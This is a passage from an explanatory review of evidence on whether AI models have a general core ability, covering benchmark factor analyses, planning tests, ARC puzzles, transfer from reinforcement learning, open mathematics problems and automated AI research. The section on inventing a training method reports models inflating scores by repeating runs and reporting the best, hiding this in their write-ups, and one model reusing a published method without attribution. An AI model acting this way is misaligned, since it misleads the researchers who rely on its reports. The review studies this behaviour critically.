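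Most of these studies pool models from several years. Krakauer instead asked whether the general factor had changed over time, using four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
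| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On his interpretation, the factor was strongest when every company was training larger models in much the same way, and it weakened as companies began to specialise and to release models trained to reason at length. If so, general ability was partly a side effect of similar training, and new training methods could make models' skills less correlated.

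The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for parallel analysis. In the previous period, which had seven models, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With four models, that would happen more often. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, but it still compares only eight models with seven. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy for the best models. When every model scores close to the maximum, small chance differences determine their order, and correlations between tests fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

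When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing any, the first component of the four tests always explained at least 90% of the variance. With a fifth test, on graduate-level science, adding the model DeepSeek V3 changed the tests' weights in the first component. Krakauer calls this "the Great Rotation", but the weights rotated by only 6.4 degrees, so the old and new weights were still more than 99% aligned.

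He also subtracted the first component from the scores on all five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade one ability against another, but the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. Because the five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting the component leaves each model with scores above and below its own average that must roughly cancel out. Five tests with no trade-offs would give an average correlation of about −0.25.

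The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This suggests that some skills group together beneath the general factor, though only 19 models had scores on all five tests.

### Budgets, dates and shared data

Tests can correlate strongly even when they have no abilities in common, unlike Thomson's tests, which correlate because they overlap. Suppose two tests draw on 100 abilities each, with none shared, and each score is the sum of its abilities. A larger training budget improves every ability slightly, so any two abilities correlate at 0.05. If each ability has a variance of 1, the two scores have a covariance of 100 × 100 × 0.05, or 500. Each score has a variance of 100 + 9,900 × 0.05, or 595. The tests therefore correlate at 500/595, or 0.84. Adding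 up many abilities cancels out most of their independent variation, while the small effect of the budget accumulates.

Newer models usually have larger budgets and better training methods, so release date is one way to check whether these advantages explain the correlations between tests. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of five tests. Removing the trend reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the tests stayed positive. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment reduced the largest factor from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the tests share, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no reduction.

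Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters instead. This lowered the average correlation among 19 tasks, most of them reasoning puzzles, from 0.64 to 0.48. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, and Kearns thought it was largely a stand-in for model size. His preferred analysis, which included size and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, gave two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%.

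But when Kearns left size out and kept the allowance for levelling off, the factors hardly changed, so the allowance probably split the dominant factor. Zhu made a similar allowance with different data, and the first factor became more dominant. A result that changes direction with a technical choice like this is weak evidence about how many abilities models have.

Adjusting for date or size can also remove too much. If companies have been steadily improving a real core, adjusting for date would remove that improvement along with the rest of the trend. The general factor that remains after these adjustments shows only that date and size don't fully explain why models that are good at one test are good at others. It could still come from differences in spending or skill between companies that release models of similar size in the same month.

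Other influences are harder to measure, such as how much training text each company has gathered and how much it overlaps with other companies' text. Companies also train for the benchmarks they know customers look at, so a company can raise its scores on a set of unrelated tests. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 models provide far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

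### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. The first principal component of the scores accounted for about half the variation, with positive weights on all the benchmarks that counted most. The second component was much smaller, barely larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

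Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these results. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves this ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so companies work on all of these abilities, and the scores still rise together.

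The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one improvement carried over to everything. But a model could have a deep ability and still benefit from specialised training, and a company might pay for that training just to gain a few more points.

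The deep world doesn't require a compact core either, since the single ability could take up most of a model's weights.

Factor analysis can produce a general factor when there is no core, as in Thomson's example. It can also miss a core that exists, because it only explains differences between models. The ADeLe Team, which developed another way to evaluate models, points out that an ability shared by every model produces no factor. If all the leading models had the same reasoning mechanism and differed only in what they knew, an analysis of their scores would find factors for knowledge and no sign of the mechanism.

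The ADeLe Team defined 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and rated how much of each a question demands. It then used a model's results on the rated questions to set the model's level for each ability. The team used these to predict how 15 models would do on kinds of task that were not used to set the levels. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first about 80% of the time. The levels are therefore useful, but people chose the 18 abilities, and the method doesn't show whether a model uses one mechanism or many to meet the demands.

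Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart with a benchmark that tests an unusual skill and doesn't appear in the training data. Scores on it should follow the general factor in the deep world, but much less in the contingent world, because no company would have worked on that skill. However, it is hard to tell which skills are unusual, since nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make such exceptions look more common than they are.

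Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this test by adapting three tasks that psychologists use with people. Models had to complete patterns in a grid, search boxes for hidden tokens, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Among ten models, the average score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of the pattern task correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. The first result fits the deep world and the second fits the contingent world, although the second may only show that some otherwise capable models are bad at reading images.

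An experiment would be more decisive than any comparison of finished models. Researchers could take two copies of one model, give one extra training in a single subject, and measure which scores on unrelated tests improve. Apart from the extra training, the two copies would have the same budget, release date and training data.

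## Performance on unfamiliar problems, 2019 to 2026

Researchers can also look for a general core by giving models problems unlike those they trained on. A core should still work on such problems, but separate skills should be of little use. Planning problems let researchers compare language models directly with the older general solvers, which still run and can attempt the same problems.

### Planning with scrambled names

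In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking problems, none with more than five blocks. It solved about a third of them. They then gave everything a misleading name, so that picking up a block became "attack" and putting it down became "succumb". The solutions were the same, but GPT-4 now solved fewer than one in twenty. A planning program treats names only as labels, so the change would not have affected it. GPT-4 seemed to depend on what it had read about stacking blocks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 98% of the original problems and 53% of the renamed ones.

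*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) set a much harder test. The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems in each, including some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the problem in PDDL, the input language for the planners, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write out the whole plan without tools, and a separate program checked the result. The planners had 30 minutes for each problem. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

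The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain were solved by LAMA, by Scorpion Maidu (which won the competition's satisficing track in 2023) and by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini | Gemini, names scrambled | Did Gemini recognise the scrambled domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
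| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| All (360) | 204 | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

GPT-5 solved 205 problems with ordinary names and 152 with scrambled ones. Older models did far worse. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with scrambled ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

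Gemini and the planners had different strengths. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path, collecting single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. LAMA's estimate of the distance to the goal ignores delete lists, the facts that each action makes false, so it treats one spanner as enough for all the nuts. The estimate therefore doesn't steer LAMA towards collecting more until the worker has walked past them. Gemini solved every Spanner problem, but only about half as many Rovers problems as LAMA. It also failed nine of the 45 Miconic problems, which involve operating a lift, while both planners solved them all.

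Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised problems. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the actions alone. It consistently recognised four domains, so it may have used strategies it remembered for them. It never named the original in the other four. If its success had depended on recognising the problem, its score should have fallen much further in those four than in the first four, but it lost seven problems in each group. This is good evidence that Gemini can plan from a formal description without knowing what it describes. It is weaker evidence about truly new domains, since all eight were public before Gemini's training, and a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it.

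Gemini's methods are also partly domain-specific. In Blocksworld, it often uses the old trick of putting all the blocks on the table first. Corrêa and colleagues describe its approach as a mixture of such tricks and general problem-solving techniques.

Gemini wrote many more tokens of reasoning when familiar names in the planning problems were scrambled, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Even on ordinary problems, language models need far more hardware than LAMA. LAMA runs on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finishes in seconds, while the DeepSeek-R1 model needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Newell described a trade-off between generality and power in methods, and language models face a similar one between generality and computing resources. They can take on a far wider range of problems than LAMA, but they use much more computing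 power on each one.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to have the language model write a planner for a whole domain. In Chen, Zenn and colleagues' *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), a model is given the domain and two small problems, then writes a Python program that chooses an action in any situation. These programs solved more competition problems than standard planners within the same limits on time and memory, including problems with hundreds of objects. Some models did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names.

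*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) improved such programs by a kind of artificial evolution. The language model combines and alters the best planners found so far, and the system discards planners that produce long plans. On a scale where 1 is best, its planners averaged 0.91, against 0.93 for the leading general planners. GenePlan's planners took about half a second per problem, and each domain cost $1.82 to set up.

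GPS needed a person to supply knowledge about each new domain, and here a language model supplies it for less than two dollars. If intelligence has a compact core, adding a new domain should cost little. But each program the model writes works in only one domain, and Murray and colleagues credit the model's vast training set for the knowledge needed to write it.

### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. For example, every closed outline in the first grid of each pair might be filled with yellow in the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles should not help much.

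| Test | What the solver has to do | Notable scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 87.5%, by a preview of OpenAI's o3 using a great deal of computation (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Do the same with harder rules, often several at once | 24.03% by the best contest entry of 2025, 91.25% by the best of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Play a game without being told its rules or goal | 62.7% or 99.9% by GPT-6 Astra, depending on the setup |

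Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 that year, with systems that could run offline. These systems were built for ARC, so their success is little evidence of how well they would do on other kinds of problems. It does show that the score can rise from 24% to 91% without a general-purpose model.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to being in an unfamiliar place. The model has to explore, form a theory of how the game works and remember what it has tried. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored badly on these simple two-dimensional games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test setup. When the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the record grew long, its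 score tripled. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup.

Its successor showed a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and a test cost of $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with a different setup, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore reflect missing memory rather than missing ability. The near-perfect score may also overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, because ARC-AGI-3 had been public for about six months by then. Companies could have trained their models on many similar games, even without access to the hidden ones.

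ARC Prize plots scores against cost because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence. By that measure, very small networks have done surprisingly well. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built one with only 7 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained it without any text. It guesses the answer grid, then repeatedly uses the same two layers to improve a set of working notes and the guess. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several large language models of the time.

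The network's training was very narrow, although the result looks like a compact core. It practised on the example grids from the same puzzles that it later had to complete, in hundreds of versions with the colours changed or the grid rotated. ARC Prize had tested the effect of this kind of training on a similar network with 27 million parameters, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. That network scored 31% when it trained only on examples from the test puzzles, against 41% with the full training set. So most of its success came from fitting those particular puzzles, and little from general knowledge about puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained separate networks for Sudoku and mazes, which reused the training recipe but not the learned weights.

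Isaac Liao and Albert Gu took this further with a network of about 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle untrained and searches for a short description of the grids, including the missing one. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The network solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but Liao and Gu had built useful assumptions into its design, such as that swapping two colours everywhere shouldn't change the rule. Like the suffix trees in the AIXI approximation, these assumptions make a small learner practical by limiting what it can learn easily.

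### Extra training in one subject

Tests of unfamiliar problems don't establish what a model has already seen. Researchers can control for this better by training a model in one subject and testing it in others. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code is an obvious candidate for improving performance in other subjects, since it might teach a model to reason more carefully about everything.

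In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 existing open models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other fields. But the models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate written solutions, while another used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The imitating copy often became worse at other kinds of task, while the reinforcement learning copy improved at mathematics and also did well in other fields.

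How much models improve from training in other areas depends on the field. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas and trained models on separate areas using reinforcement learning. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other areas, but made substantial progress on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only after training on those areas directly. Mathematics, code and science are more common in pretraining text than the other three. A single general skill that improved with any training should have helped in all six areas. The results fit better with the explanation that reinforcement learning helps a model use what it learned in pretraining more effectively.

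An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues supports that interpretation. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were accurate. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The training had apparently strengthened habits that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had, such as working through problems in computer code. An experiment that finds transfer therefore needs a second control, in which a copy of the model gets the same amount of training with random rewards.

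Yang Yue and colleagues found another sign that reinforcement learning draws on existing abilities. The models they trained this way solved more problems than the originals with one attempt at each, but with hundreds of attempts at each, the originals solved at least as many.

These experiments used fairly short training and open models with far fewer parameters than the leading ones. Companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning and train on many more kinds of task, so their models may have learned something the small ones did not. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's progress in planning probably came from its training in reasoning. That would be an impressive case of transfer if the training included no planning, but OpenAI hasn't published a list of the tasks it used.

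### Open problems in mathematics

An open problem is unfamiliar in at least one important way, because the training data contains no solution to it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

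In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these problems were fully solved, and that 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A typical result took about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro model's computing time, at a cost the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000.

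Most AI results are general proofs, which need an argument that covers infinitely many cases at once. GPS had no way of producing such an argument about the bridges of Königsberg. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, which an AI could find by searching through enormous numbers of examples until one breaks the conjecture. That method would be closer to generate-and-test than to understanding. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, among human results over the previous decade.

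Whether these arguments contain new ideas is a separate question. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all have a real part of at most 7/8. This was a major step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The paper includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. A model that has read most of mathematics is well placed to combine methods from distant fields, so its knowledge may explain part of the success. But something in the model still has to choose which methods to combine and make them fit, and it has to do this in areas as different as number theory and the theory of computation.

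Lists of solved problems also leave out the failures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on around 9% of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran a more controlled test on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem and had to produce a proof in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Bloom had chosen the 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest, so a low score was likely. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports another test, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Four systems between them got a passing grade on seven.

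Even the lowest of these success rates is remarkable, since human specialists had failed to solve the problems. djbinder recalls that a few years earlier, people were mocking language models because they couldn't reliably multiply. But mathematics is one broad field, and a model could be extremely good at it without being as good at unfamiliar problems in other fields.

### Inventing a training method

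*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the human method, called SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training too early for their training data to include SDPO. Each was given 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with an idea, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

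GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% before accounting for how much it slowed training. This improvement seems to have come from older methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. If runs of the same method vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method is useless. Both models' reasoning included the fact that repetition would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

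Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying where its method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. In a further test, Fable 5 could read the whole paper and still couldn't match the original score. A lack of original ideas therefore doesn't fully explain why the models fell short. They also had trouble making a known idea work, which takes many small decisions about code, settings and how to interpret disappointing results.

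### Checkable answers or a growing general ability

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Automatic checks help because a company can use them to reward a model on millions of practice problems, and the model can use them to discard its own bad attempts. Proofs, plans and puzzle games can all be checked this way. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

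If this is right, much of AI's apparent generality comes from the many fields where answers can be checked, and its ability should remain uneven in fields where they can't. That fits a collection of learned skills better than a compact core, though a core might also need feedback to develop.

The training-method experiment is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, because the models could check their progress against a numerical score and still failed. A narrower version, which requires checks to be fast, cheap and exact, still fits the result. A model can test a step in a proof in seconds, and Lean gives the same answer every time. Testing a training method takes hours on expensive chips, and luck affects the score. A company also can't easily give a model a million practice projects of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 suggests another qualification, since each game detected whether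 a player had finished a level, but GPT-5.6 Sol did badly until it could keep its reasoning.

The rival explanation is that models have a general ability that is still growing, and that AI research requires more of it than the problems they already solve. On this view, performance on open-ended tasks should also improve, though somewhat later, and there is some evidence that it is improving. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to have AI do his job, and it failed every task. By October, the best models averaged 65% on a larger set of the organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). The second figure allows partial credit and covers different tasks, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. Still, models that were good only where answers are easy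 to check probably would not score this well on such work.

Overall progress has also sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Models can evidently help a great deal with parts of research, such as writing code and running experiments, before they can complete a whole project alone. But METR's estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, and benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, so the index would rise quickly under either explanation.

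To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare tasks that take skilled people equally long but differ in how easily a computer can check the result. The mathematics problems and the training-method task differ in ease of checking, but also in length, cost and the kind of knowledge they need. If the gap between matched tasks narrowed as models improved, and companies had not found easier ways to check the open-ended ones, a growing general ability would be the better explanation. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test, for which they will need another method that people have developed but the models haven't read about.
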